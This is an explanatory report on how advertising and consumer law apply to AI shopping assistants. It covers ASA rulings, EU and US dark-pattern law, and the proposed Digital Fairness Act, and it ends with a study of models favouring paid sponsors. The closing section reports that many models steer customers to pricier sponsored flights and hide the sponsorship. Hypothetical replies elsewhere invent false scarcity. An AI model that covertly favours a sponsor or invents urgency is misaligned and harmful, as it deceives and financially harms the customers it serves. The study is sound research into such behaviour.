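ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* explains that the Code covers ads and not the products they promote, so the ASA can't comment on what an AI assistant does or fails to do. If an ad promises that an assistant gives sound dietary advice, the ASA can ask the developer for evidence, but it has no say when the assistant gives bad advice, because that is a fault in the product.

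The distinction between ad and product works well for ChatGPT, where the answer is the product and the box below it is an ad. A shop's assistant is harder to classify because it both serves customers and sells to them. The CAP Code's clause on companies' own websites suggests that the ASA would treat the assistant's replies as marketing. That would hold even if an outside firm had built the assistant, because CAP regards a website as a company's own even if a contractor runs it. The ICC is less definite. Its *Responsible AI in marketing* (2026) puts AI in customer service outside the guide's scope but repeats that all marketing must be honest and truthful.

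The ruling closest to a case of a machine writing a sales message concerned Phlo Clinic, an online health service. On 2 December 2024 the ASA's monitoring software found a Google search ad for the clinic with the text "Weight loss Injections". All weight-loss injections in the UK are prescription-only medicines, which companies may not advertise to the public.

Phlo had used Google's Dynamic Search Ads, which generated that headline automatically. Phlo told the ASA that the tool had based the text on the user's search term. Google said the tool drew on the advertiser's website, and that advertisers chose whether to use it. Phlo also said it had withdrawn the ad, and others in the same format, before the investigation began.

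The ASA upheld the case anyway in July 2025, after consulting the medicines regulator, which was concerned that the phrase would lead people to request a prescription drug. The ASA welcomed Phlo's tighter internal checks and told it not to promote such medicines to the public again. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* describes an earlier case in which it also held the advertiser responsible, after Google's automated tools produced a display ad for the pyjama maker Stripe & Stare.

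By the same reasoning, a shop would be responsible for whatever its assistant told customers, including things nobody at the shop had thought of. That is a heavier burden than Phlo's, because an advertiser can look through a list of generated headlines, but an assistant may write thousands of different replies a day.

### When a commission is enough

A 2026 ruling bears more directly on assistants that recommend things. Gemma Markland posted an Instagram video of herself putting new cushions on a bed at home. She had bought the cushions herself, and the seller had neither paid her nor asked for the post. Viewers who commented "LINK" received a link to her Amazon page, and she earned a commission if they bought the cushions through it.

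The ASA decided that the commission made the post an ad, and ruled that it wasn't obviously identifiable as one because viewers would have taken it for a personal recommendation. Markland's Amazon page carried the words "Earns commissions", but Osborne Clarke notes that people saw them only after following the link, which was too late. The ASA published the ruling against the company selling the cushions and not against Markland, which Browne Jacobson (2026) describes as long-standing policy.

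A general-purpose assistant that earned commission on its recommendations would be in much the same position as Markland. If the ASA followed its usual policy, it might rule against a vacuum cleaner maker because an assistant the maker had never dealt with had praised its product and earned commission from a marketplace. That would give the maker a reason to complain to the marketplace, but it wouldn't put much pressure on the assistant's owner. The ASA also has less reach if the owner is abroad. The Code covers paid ads that target people in the UK wherever the advertiser is, but it covers unpaid online marketing only if the marketer is registered or licensed in the UK or the website has a ".uk" address.

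### Is "Sponsored" a good enough label?

OpenAI brought ads to ChatGPT in the UK on 11 August 2026, with the same "Sponsored" label it uses elsewhere. In *Advertising in ChatGPT*, the lawyers Farnham, Mason and Deamer (2026) say this label may not be enough. They note that CAP warns companies against the word in its guidance, because readers can interpret it in different ways. The ASA's consumer research supports using a plain "Ad".

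The ASA can be strict about how advertisements are labelled. In 2025 the online pharmacy Zava paid Mumsnet, a British parenting site, to publish an article called "Medicated weight loss, an expert guide", with the words "Created by ZAVA" under the title. The ASA investigated whether readers would recognise the article as marketing, along with two other issues, and upheld all three. It investigated Mumsnet as well as Zava on one of them.

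ChatGPT's design is clearer than Zava's because the ad sits in its own box under a finished answer, and the ASA considers context. But an advertiser who finds the label too weak can't change it, because OpenAI designs the box and chooses the label's wording. Farnham and colleagues still expect regulators to hold the retailer ultimately responsible for the ad. OpenAI's advertising policy also requires advertisers to make sure that people can tell their ads from ChatGPT's replies, but an advertiser can do this only through the headline, text and picture it supplies.

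### The duties in EU law

The EU's main rule on hidden advertising is in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. A business misleads people by omission if it fails to make its commercial intent clear, the context doesn't reveal it, and the omission is likely to change what an average consumer decides. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, such as paying for editorial content that promotes a product without making the payment clear. Since 2022 the list has included showing search results that conceal paid ads or payments for a higher ranking.

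Payment can take forms other than money. In a 2021 case about a promotion by the clothing retailer Peek & Cloppenburg in the magazine *Grazia*, the EU's Court of Justice held that letting a publisher use photographs for free could count as payment. A developer that received free data or free access to a retailer's stock system in return for favourable mentions could therefore be taking payment.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each ad when they show it, say on whose behalf it appears and who paid for it, and explain the main reasons the user is seeing it. The Act defines a platform as a service that stores information for users and spreads it to the public, as a social network does. A chatbot reply goes to one person, so it is doubtful that Article 26 covers it. The Act also defines an advertisement as something a platform shows in return for payment,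 which excludes a shop's promotion of its own goods.

Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure that AI is involved, but not that anyone has been paid. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that talk to people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Generated text, images and sound must also carry a mark that software can detect, though EU lawmakers gave systems already on the market a few more months to meet that requirement.

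### "Made by AI" and "paid for"

A "made by AI" disclosure lets people know how a message was produced, so they can allow for a machine's mistakes or for a picture of something that never happened, while a "paid for" disclosure lets them know whose interests the message serves, so they can allow for a motive. A poster that a copywriter wrote for a vacuum cleaner maker is paid for but not made by AI. ChatGPT's answer about vacuum cleaners is made by AI and, according to OpenAI, nobody has paid for it. The introduction that an OpenAI model writes for an ad placement is both made by AI and paid for.

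An AI label and an advertising label can't replace each other, and an AI label on its own might even work against the user. Farnham and colleagues suggest that people may assume a machine's answer is neutral. If they are right, "You are chatting with an AI" could make a customer less suspicious of a reply that favours the £300 vacuum cleaner.

UK law has no general requirement to disclose AI in ads. The ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising* (2025) suggests that advertisers consider whether people would be misled without a disclosure and, if so, whether the disclosure would clarify the ad's message or contradict it. For example, if a skin cream ad uses a generated face to exaggerate the results, a note that AI made the picture doesn't help, because the claim about the cream is still false. But a note that an influencer is AI-generated could correct the belief that the influencer is a real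 person.

The ICC's guide takes the same position and adds the example of an AI-generated person who looks like a real dentist recommending a product. The IAB, an American trade body, has tried to draw up more detailed categories. According to AdExchanger, its framework exempts a generated background behind a product but asks for disclosure when a real person's digital double appears in an invented event, such as running a whole marathon at under four minutes a mile. These categories are easier to check than a general principle, but they concern pictures and give little guidance on advice.

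### The four replies, and what the codes miss

If the vacuum cleaner shop is British and its assistant is on its own website, all four replies are probably ads under the CAP Code. That includes Reply A, the fair comparison that points customers to the £130 model, because CAP advises that a seller's comparative claims are likely to be covered. An ad is allowed if it follows the Code, and Reply A easily does. Reply B, which admits that the shop earns more on the £300 model, also complies. Reply D breaks the Code because "only two left" is false. The ICC code also tells sellers not to obscure a product's availability.

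Reply C, which recommends the £300 model and hides the margin, probably complies. The shop's name is at the top of the page, so the commercial intent is clear from the context. Ads can also mislead by leaving things out, but the omissions that normally matter are facts about the offer, such as the price or how well the product works. The ICC's list of such facts includes a sponsorship or agreement with another company, but not the seller's profit. The FTC's endorsement rules wouldn't help the customer either, because nobody is pretending to be independent of the shop. So the codes treat a reply that suits the customer's needs the same as one that costs the customer £170 more.

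The answer changes if the assistant presents itself as independent. The Code forbids marketers from falsely implying that they are acting outside their trade, so a shop that called its assistant "the impartial vacuum guide" would run a serious risk of breaching the Code with Reply C. A general-purpose assistant that earned a commission would also need to disclose the commission before the customer clicked.

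Even when an assistant is discussing the shop's own products, whether the Code applies depends on the channel. It probably covers a typed reply on the website. If a customer phones and an AI voice gives the same reply, the exclusion for live spoken communications may apply, although its drafters are unlikely to have had software in mind. If a customer emails to ask about the filter on a vacuum cleaner they already own, and the assistant recommends a new machine, the shop could argue that the Code doesn't apply because the reply is correspondence about a past purchase.

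The rules leave a wider gap when a company ranks products by its own earnings and no outsider pays. Suppose an online retailer's assistant sorts forty vacuum cleaners by profit margin and presents the top three as the best matches. The EU's ban on hidden payments for ranking doesn't apply, because nobody has paid for a place. A related EU rule requires websites that compare different sellers' goods to explain the main factors behind the ranking, but it doesn't cover a retailer selling only its own stock. If the shop makes £75 more on a £300 model than on a £130 one, it doesn't have to disclose that, though it would have to disclose a £75 payment from a manufacturer for a better ranking.

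The codes work least well when AI agents talk to each other. Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to find a quiet vacuum cleaner for a small flat, and the agent asks the shop's AI assistant. The assistant recommends the £300 model and clearly labels its message as commercial. The customer's agent may consider the label or ignore it, but it tells the customer only that the £300 model is the best match. The customer never sees an ad label, though every party may have followed the rules.

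The CAP Code defines a consumer as anyone "likely to see" a marketing communication, which doesn't fit a customer whose shopping agent received the message for them. The ICC's definition works better because it covers anyone whom marketing can reasonably be expected to affect. But the ICC judges an ad by the impression it makes on a reasonable consumer, and it isn't clear what that impression is when software relays the message. A rule could require shopping agents to pass on any commercial label they receive, but the agent's developer would have to implement it, and the developer is neither the advertiser nor, in most cases, a publisher.

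### Is self-regulation flexible enough?

The ICC argues that self-regulation responds faster than legislation, avoids a patchwork of national rules and reduces governments' workload. The Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026) similarly argues that consistent, industry-led standards are the best way to prevent harm. Advertisers also have a commercial reason to comply with the codes, since people who don't trust ads are less likely to respond to them.

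The Phlo case supports the industry on this point, because a general ban on advertising prescription medicines applied to a software-generated headline without a new rule about software. The system also handles large numbers of ads. The ASA and CAP reported that their work led to 22,383 ads being amended or removed in 2025, and that their AI monitoring system scanned nearly 60 million.

Compliance with disclosure rules is weaker. In a study published in May 2025, the ASA collected 50,000 pieces of content from 509 British influencer accounts on Instagram and TikTok and had staff check a sample of the ads. About 57% followed the disclosure rules, up from 35% in 2021, so the rules have some effect. But after years of guidance and published rulings, 9% still used unclear labels and 34% had no disclosure.

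Part of the reason may be that breaking the Code has few consequences. The ASA can't fine anyone, and it published its ruling on Phlo seven months after it saw the ad. It can, however, refer stubborn cases to Trading Standards, which has legal powers. The ASA's chair, Nicky Morgan, acknowledges that calls to ban or regulate advertising are growing, and its chief executive warns that the industry has to find a more sustainable way to fund the system. An industry-funded regulator is in an awkward position if the companies it most needs money from also sell the new kinds of ad.

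Flexible wording also does little if nobody finds the breach. Scanning works on influencers because their posts stay up for anyone to see. The shop's assistant writes each reply once, for one customer, and a customer who gets Reply C has no reason to complain. The Code requires the shop to have evidence for its claims, but that rule doesn't make it keep every conversation, as American brokers must. The ASA could still pose as a customer and ask a few hundred shops' assistants the same question about small flats. That would catch some false claims, but to find a hidden margin the ASA would have to ask the shops for their system prompts.

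## When does persuasion become an unlawful dark pattern?

The ASA can't fine a shop whose assistant invents a shortage of vacuum cleaners, but regulators with legal powers can. A case over how Amazon signed up subscribers cost the company $2.5 billion in 2025. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010, but most of the statutes that regulators use against such designs are broader and don't contain the term. A regulator therefore has to show that a design misled people, trapped them or distorted their decisions, not just that it was irritating or one-sided.

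### The American tests

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, with a separate test for each. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that any particular customer was misled, as the media-policy group Free Press (2026) noted in comments to the agency.

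Under the definition Congress adopted in 1994, the FTC must prove three things to show that a practice is unfair: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Because the test does not require a false statement, it can cover designs such as a badly placed button that charges people who press it by accident.

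The third American test applies only to subscriptions and similar deals that keep charging customers until they cancel. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) requires online sellers to disclose the important terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA is narrow, but it lets the FTC seek fines for a first violation, which Section 5 alone usually doesn't. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's quickest way of recovering customers' money under Section 5. A shop therefore risks less by tricking an American customer into buying one vacuum cleaner than by tricking the same customer into a monthly filter subscription.

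### What Amazon's and Epic's staff knew

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. According to the FTC, Amazon repeatedly offered Prime at checkout and often made it harder to find the option to buy without it. The FTC also said that some buttons that completed a purchase did not make clear that the customer was also joining Prime.

People could join Amazon Prime in one or two clicks, but cancelling took at least six clicks through four pages with a total of fifteen options. Amazon internally called this process Iliad, after Homer's epic about a long war. The company simplified it in April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

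The FTC's evidence included internal comments that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and that unwanted subscriptions were "an unspoken cancer". The agency also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected clearer designs because they would have reduced revenue.

In September 2025, days before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon settled on 25 September, in the first week of the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also has to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, make cancelling as easy as joining, and pay for an independent supervisor to check that it complies.

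The case settled, so no jury decided whether the Iliad process was unlawful. The judge ruled on the order in which Amazon did things, which is much easier to prove than manipulation.

The FTC's earlier case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, relied on unfairness. Players could accidentally buy an item while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, while a screen was loading, or by pressing a button next to the preview button. More than a million users complained, and employees warned that "huge" numbers of players were paying for things they hadn't meant to buy.

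According to the FTC, Epic used internal testing to make its cancel and refund features harder to find, and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. In December 2022, Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The order also barred Epic from charging players without their clear consent or locking people out for disputing a charge.

### The European and British tests

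The EU's general test comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice is unfair if the trader falls short of professional care and the practice "materially distorts" the behaviour of an average consumer. A practice does this when it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly enough to include entering a shop. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, and for these a regulator does not have to show that they affected anyone's decision.

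Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a general ban on dark patterns. It prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it covers only platforms, and it does not apply to practices already covered by the 2005 directive or EU data protection law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, describes this as a deliberate gap.

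The Commission first penalised a company under Article 25 in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. The Article 25 breach concerned the blue tick, which X had once given to accounts whose owners it had checked and then sold to anyone who paid. Users could therefore no longer rely on it to tell which accounts were genuine.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025 and carries the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but a regulator must also show that the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision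 must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The company does not have to intend the harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same condition about harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from the ban.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules that had put the EU directive into British law. The new rules, in force since April 2025, keep the directive's basic approach, including the average consumer standard and a list of practices that are always unfair, and add fake reviews to that list. The larger change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which used to have to take a trader to court, can now decide for itself that the trader broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

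In an earlier British case, the CMA objected to countdown timers and claims such as "Running out!" on the deals website Wowcher because they could mislead shoppers into thinking they had to buy quickly. It also objected to a pre-ticked box that signed customers up for a paid membership. In 2024 Wowcher agreed to change these practices and give customers more than £4 million in credit.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

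The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100, is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after the Act enters into force.

The Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and move its content into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission wants this partly so that it can enforce the rules itself. At present it can only coordinate national authorities, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports.

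Article 10 of the proposal contains a general ban on interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but this ban would cover every trader with an online interface, including a shop that sells vacuum cleaners. Behind it stands a list of ten designs that would be unlawful in all circumstances. Several are familiar from ordinary websites:

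- false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*;
- fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*;
- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, or making the highlighted option look like the only one, according to Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*.

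The Commission could add designs to the list without a new law. It could also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in cases that affect consumers across much of the EU. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

The rules on AI agents are the newest part of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. Article 26 would apply to software that can make contracts for a consumer without human intervention. On first use, the consumer would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some purchases (such as those above a certain price) or none, and could change that choice at any time. Article 26 would cover both independent agents that buy from many shops and a retailer's own shopping assistant, according to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by two lawyers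 at the Irish firm William Fry.

If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, even if the consumer had told it to buy without asking. Legal 500 concludes that an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. This would give developers a commercial reason to avoid commissions, because frequent interruptions make an agent less useful.

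Another article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new rules. For example, an agent that asked for confirmation in a confusing way could break both rules.

### Critics of the proposal

Before the text appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the Commission in October 2025 that existing law already covered manipulative design and false urgency. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, partly agrees. She writes that existing law often prohibits these designs but hasn't stopped them from spreading, because regulators have to prove unfairness through complicated legal assessments. Amazon's case supports her point, since the FTC needed more than two years from filing its complaint to reach a settlement.

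Her own objection is to Article 17, which covers addictive features such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. It would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. She expects people to click through settings they don't understand, as they do with cookie banners, and Ströbele Romero (2026) raises the same worry in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*. The comparison is fair, though an off switch that only has to be set once would be less of a nuisance than a banner on every site.

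Lawyers have found gaps in the text. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' comments, Christoph Busch points out that the protection against free trials turning into paid subscriptions would not cover a trial that costs one euro. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the Commission's power to update the list but complain that this power covers only digital practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the Commission may create outright bans, because the EU treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for the legislature.

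The same blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities in general, but the proposed article covers only advertising that uses profiles of minors or sensitive personal data. This omission matters for AI selling because a person who tells an assistant that she is exhausted and can't cope has revealed a vulnerability, but not necessarily anything that EU law classes as sensitive. The general ban on manipulation might still protect her, but a regulator would have to prove the manipulation.

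### Would the FTC's AI statement cover a sponsor?

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) and DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) explain the reasoning. AI companies have marketed their systems as giving the best answers they can, so consumers reasonably expect the systems to aim for accuracy. A company that steers its system towards some other goal without saying so may therefore be deceiving people under Section 5.

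Those steps apply whether or not the goal is ideological. If a developer sold a vacuum cleaner maker a better position in its assistant's advice, users would be relying on the same expectation and the developer would be hiding the same kind of thing. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), reposted by Compliance Alliance, the FTC mentions that a company might steer its output "for various reasons", including compliance with state law. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen reads the statement as covering "any other undisclosed objective".

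However, the statement has a political origin. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models, particularly how state laws that require companies to alter accurate outputs may conflict with federal law. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the statement's target as undisclosed ideological objectives. The disputes behind it were not about selling consumer products such as vacuum cleaners.

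The word "accuracy" causes a second problem. Every sentence in a slanted recommendation may be accurate, so the FTC would have to argue that consumers expect the most suitable recommendation, not just a true one. That seems a reasonable reading of how AI companies advertise their assistants, but it stretches the meaning of the statement's title.

The argument fits general-purpose assistants best, because OpenAI and its competitors have promoted them as helpful and reliable. A shop has usually made no such promise about the assistant on its website.

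The FTC's 2015 policy on native advertising already treats a hidden ad as deceptive, so the agency doesn't need the new statement to deal with a paid recommendation. The statement might help when no outside sponsor paid, such as when a developer favours its own products.

Some critics want the FTC to drop the statement. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the FTC treats attempts to remove bias from AI systems as making them less accurate. ZwillGen argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. What counts as accurate also matters for sponsorship, because the statement works best when there is a neutral answer to compare with the slanted one, and there may be several defensible answers to a question about which vacuum cleaner to buy.

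The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in August, after its comment period closed on 31 July, and its Federal Register entry lists no effective date. Adopting it would not create a new offence, since a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues, according to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

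The FTC has become more cautious about pursuing companies that supply AI tools. In December 2025 it cancelled its own order against Rytr, a writing service that subscribers could use to generate customer reviews, reasoning that the complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had deceived anyone or had reason to know that its users would. By that reasoning, an AI developer whose model writes a shop's false sales claims would probably not be liable unless it knew about them, leaving the shop responsible for what its assistant says.

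### The law on Reply C and Reply D

In Reply C, the shop's assistant gives true reasons for recommending the £300 vacuum cleaner but doesn't mention that the shop earns £75 more on it than on the £130 model. In Reply D, it adds the false claim that there are "only two left". In the table, the assistant appears under the shop's own name.

| Rule | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|
| **FTC Act, deception** | Probably lawful, because shoppers expect a shop to promote its own stock | Deceptive if the claim would matter to a reasonable buyer |
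| **FTC Act, unfairness** | Unlikely to apply, since customers can compare the two models | Possible, but deception is easier to prove |
| **ROSCA** | Doesn't apply to a single purchase | Doesn't apply to a single purchase |
| **EU directive and UK 2024 Act** | Probably lawful | Misleading about availability if it is likely to affect the decision |
| **Digital Services Act, Article 25** | Doesn't apply, because the shop isn't a platform | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
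| **AI Act, Article 5** | Very unlikely to apply | A deceptive technique, but probably too little harm |
| **Digital Fairness Act (proposal)** | Might require disclosure if the assistant can place the order | On the list of banned designs, if the list covers a spoken or typed claim |

Reply D is unlawful almost everywhere, but what the regulator must prove varies. Under the EU directive, a false claim about availability is misleading only if it is likely to lead an average consumer to a different decision. The shop could argue that most of its customers would have bought the £300 model anyway. If the Digital Fairness Act became law with false low-stock claims on its list, the regulator would have to show only that the claim was false, so the shop could no longer rely on that argument.

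The AI Act's ban is a poor fit for Reply D because the customer loses at most £170 and gets a quieter vacuum cleaner in return. The Act also counts harm to groups, so a very large retailer could conceivably reach the threshold because of the number of customers affected. The ban seems better suited to an assistant that tells a customer who has just lost his job that tonight is his last chance to take out a high-interest loan.

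Reply C is harder to challenge because neither the law on omissions nor the advertising codes ordinarily require a shop to reveal its profit margin. If the assistant claimed to be impartial, leaving out the margin could make the reply deceptive under American, EU and British law.

The Digital Fairness Act could change this, but only for an assistant that can complete the purchase. According to Legal 500, its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) give sponsored suggestions and a merchant's product preferences as examples of conflicts. A shop that earns £75 more on one model has such a preference. But a shop's own assistant always has an interest in selling, so a literal reading would require a warning before every sale, and shoppers would soon ignore the warnings. Legislators would need to distinguish an ordinary wish to sell from an instruction to favour one product.

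### Why a conversation is harder to police

Amazon showed the same few screens to millions of people, so an investigator could save them, count the clicks and show them to a judge. Regulators can list dark patterns for the same reason, since a pre-ticked box looks much the same on every website.

An assistant can produce the same effect without any fixed design. Suppose a customer types "cancel my filter subscription". The assistant asks why, offers a discount, mentions how dusty small flats get, and then asks whether the customer is sure. Each message is polite and reasonable, and the next customer gets different ones. The list in the Digital Fairness Act covers repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, but a regulator would have to decide how many differently worded questions count as repeated attempts. The regulator would also have to show that a reply written by a model is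 part of how the trader "operates" its interface. The reply probably is, because the trader chose the model and wrote its instructions.

The FTC's 2024 "click to cancel" rule would have barred companies from making online subscribers talk to a chatbot or a person to cancel, unless they had signed up that way. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before most of it was due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required step in the rulemaking. American regulators can still enforce ROSCA, which requires a "simple" way to cancel, but they would have to argue each chatbot case separately.

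Test purchases are also less effective at catching dark patterns in an assistant's conversations. A single visit is enough to find a pre-ticked box that every visitor sees, but if an assistant makes a false claim about stock in one conversation out of 200, a regulator would need about 600 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

Testers could miss a dark pattern even after 600 conversations if the assistant varies its tactics by customer. A model instructed to close sales might rush only customers who sound anxious or mention a deadline. Testers who ask a plain question about small flats would never trigger this behavior, so they would need to pose as many different kinds of customers.

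No regulator in the US, the EU or the UK appears to have decided a case about a chatbot's sales tactics or how it kept people from leaving. DiResta describes an FTC action against Air AI that led to a proposed $18 million judgment, but it concerned what the company told small businesses about its products and their likely earnings. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled that Air Canada had to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the case concerned a wrong answer, not a sales tactic.

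In September 2025, as part of a study rather than a prosecution, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain among other things how they make money from people's engagement with companion chatbots. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, not sales or advertising.

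A regulator bringing the first such case would probably need the kind of evidence that the FTC had against Amazon. The shop's system prompt would be a good start, since a regulator can read an instruction such as "create urgency" as easily as the text on a button. If no such instruction exists, the regulator could look at the versions of the prompt that the shop tested, the sales each one produced and the complaints staff saw before choosing between them. But few rules require shops outside regulated industries such as broking to keep these records.

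## Do AI models favour a sponsor when a business asks them to?

A regulator who read a shop's system prompt would learn what the shop asked the assistant to do, but not how often the assistant did it. Researchers can measure how often it does by writing a system prompt that favours a sponsor, sending a model many similar requests and counting the replies that favour the sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 23 models from seven families in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*.

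### A flight to Mumbai

Each model played the assistant on a flight-booking website. In its system prompt, the researchers named three randomly chosen airlines as sponsors and asked it to favour them. The instruction was to "prioritize displaying" their flights in one version and to "guide customers towards purchasing" them in another. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two with similar schedules.

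The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699, so the sponsored one was a little over twice the price on average. The £300 vacuum cleaner was also a little over twice the price of the £130 one, but it had a quieter motor, while the more expensive flight had no comparable advantage.

Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. A second experiment measured how often the assistant brought up the sponsored flight after the customer had already picked the cheaper one and asked the assistant to book it. The table shows one recent model from each family. Where it gives a range, the rate depended on whether the customer seemed rich or poor and whether the model reasoned before answering. Each combination had 100 trials.

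| Model | Suggested the sponsored flight | Brought it up after the customer chose another | When it did, left out the sponsorship | When it did, left out the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | 0–49% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | With reasoning, 29% for poorer customers and 81% for richer ones | 56–90% | 39–52% | 3–27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | With reasoning, 43% for poorer customers and 72% for richer ones | 31–94% | 74–96% | 6–47% |
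| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 0–9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0% |

The paper's text and tables sometimes don't match. For example, in the text, Claude Opus 4.5 brings up the sponsored flight 28% of the time for poorer customers and 50% for richer ones, well below the table's figures. The ranking of the models is more reliable than any single percentage.

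The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers in any reply. The replies resembled Reply C, which gives true reasons but hides the shop's interest, rather than Reply D, which invents a shortage. Recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost always gave the price but usually left out that an airline had paid.

Claude favoured the sponsor least but hid the sponsorship most often. When it mentioned the sponsored flight, it almost never called that flight the better choice, so customers saw a fairly neutral alternative without learning why it was included. Grok disclosed the sponsorship in more than 60% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, but praised that flight above the customer's own choice in at least 93% of them. A rule that required only disclosure would do more to fix Claude's replies than Grok's.

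Claude's 28% is also an average of two very different results. Claude Opus 4.5 practically never suggested the sponsored flight with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers. This implies that it suggested the flight in over half the trials without extended thinking. A business that turns reasoning off to save money could therefore find that the same model favours the sponsor much more often.

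Newer models were not always better. Claude and Gemini favoured sponsors less with each generation, and GPT improved modestly. Among the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models, the larger ones tended to treat customers worse.

### Rich customers, poor customers and the site's commission

Models suggested the sponsored flight to richer customers 64% of the time and to poorer ones 49%. Gemini 3 Pro did so for about 65% of the richer customers and 8% of the poorer ones, based on figures in the paper's appendix. Part of the gap may be a response to urgency rather than wealth, because the poorer customers were warehouse or fast-food workers who all had an urgent problem, while the richer ones were neurosurgeons and executives flying to concerts or holidays.

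A follow-up test avoided this by giving the model the customer's wealth in dollars, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, which was 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. Wu and colleagues then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

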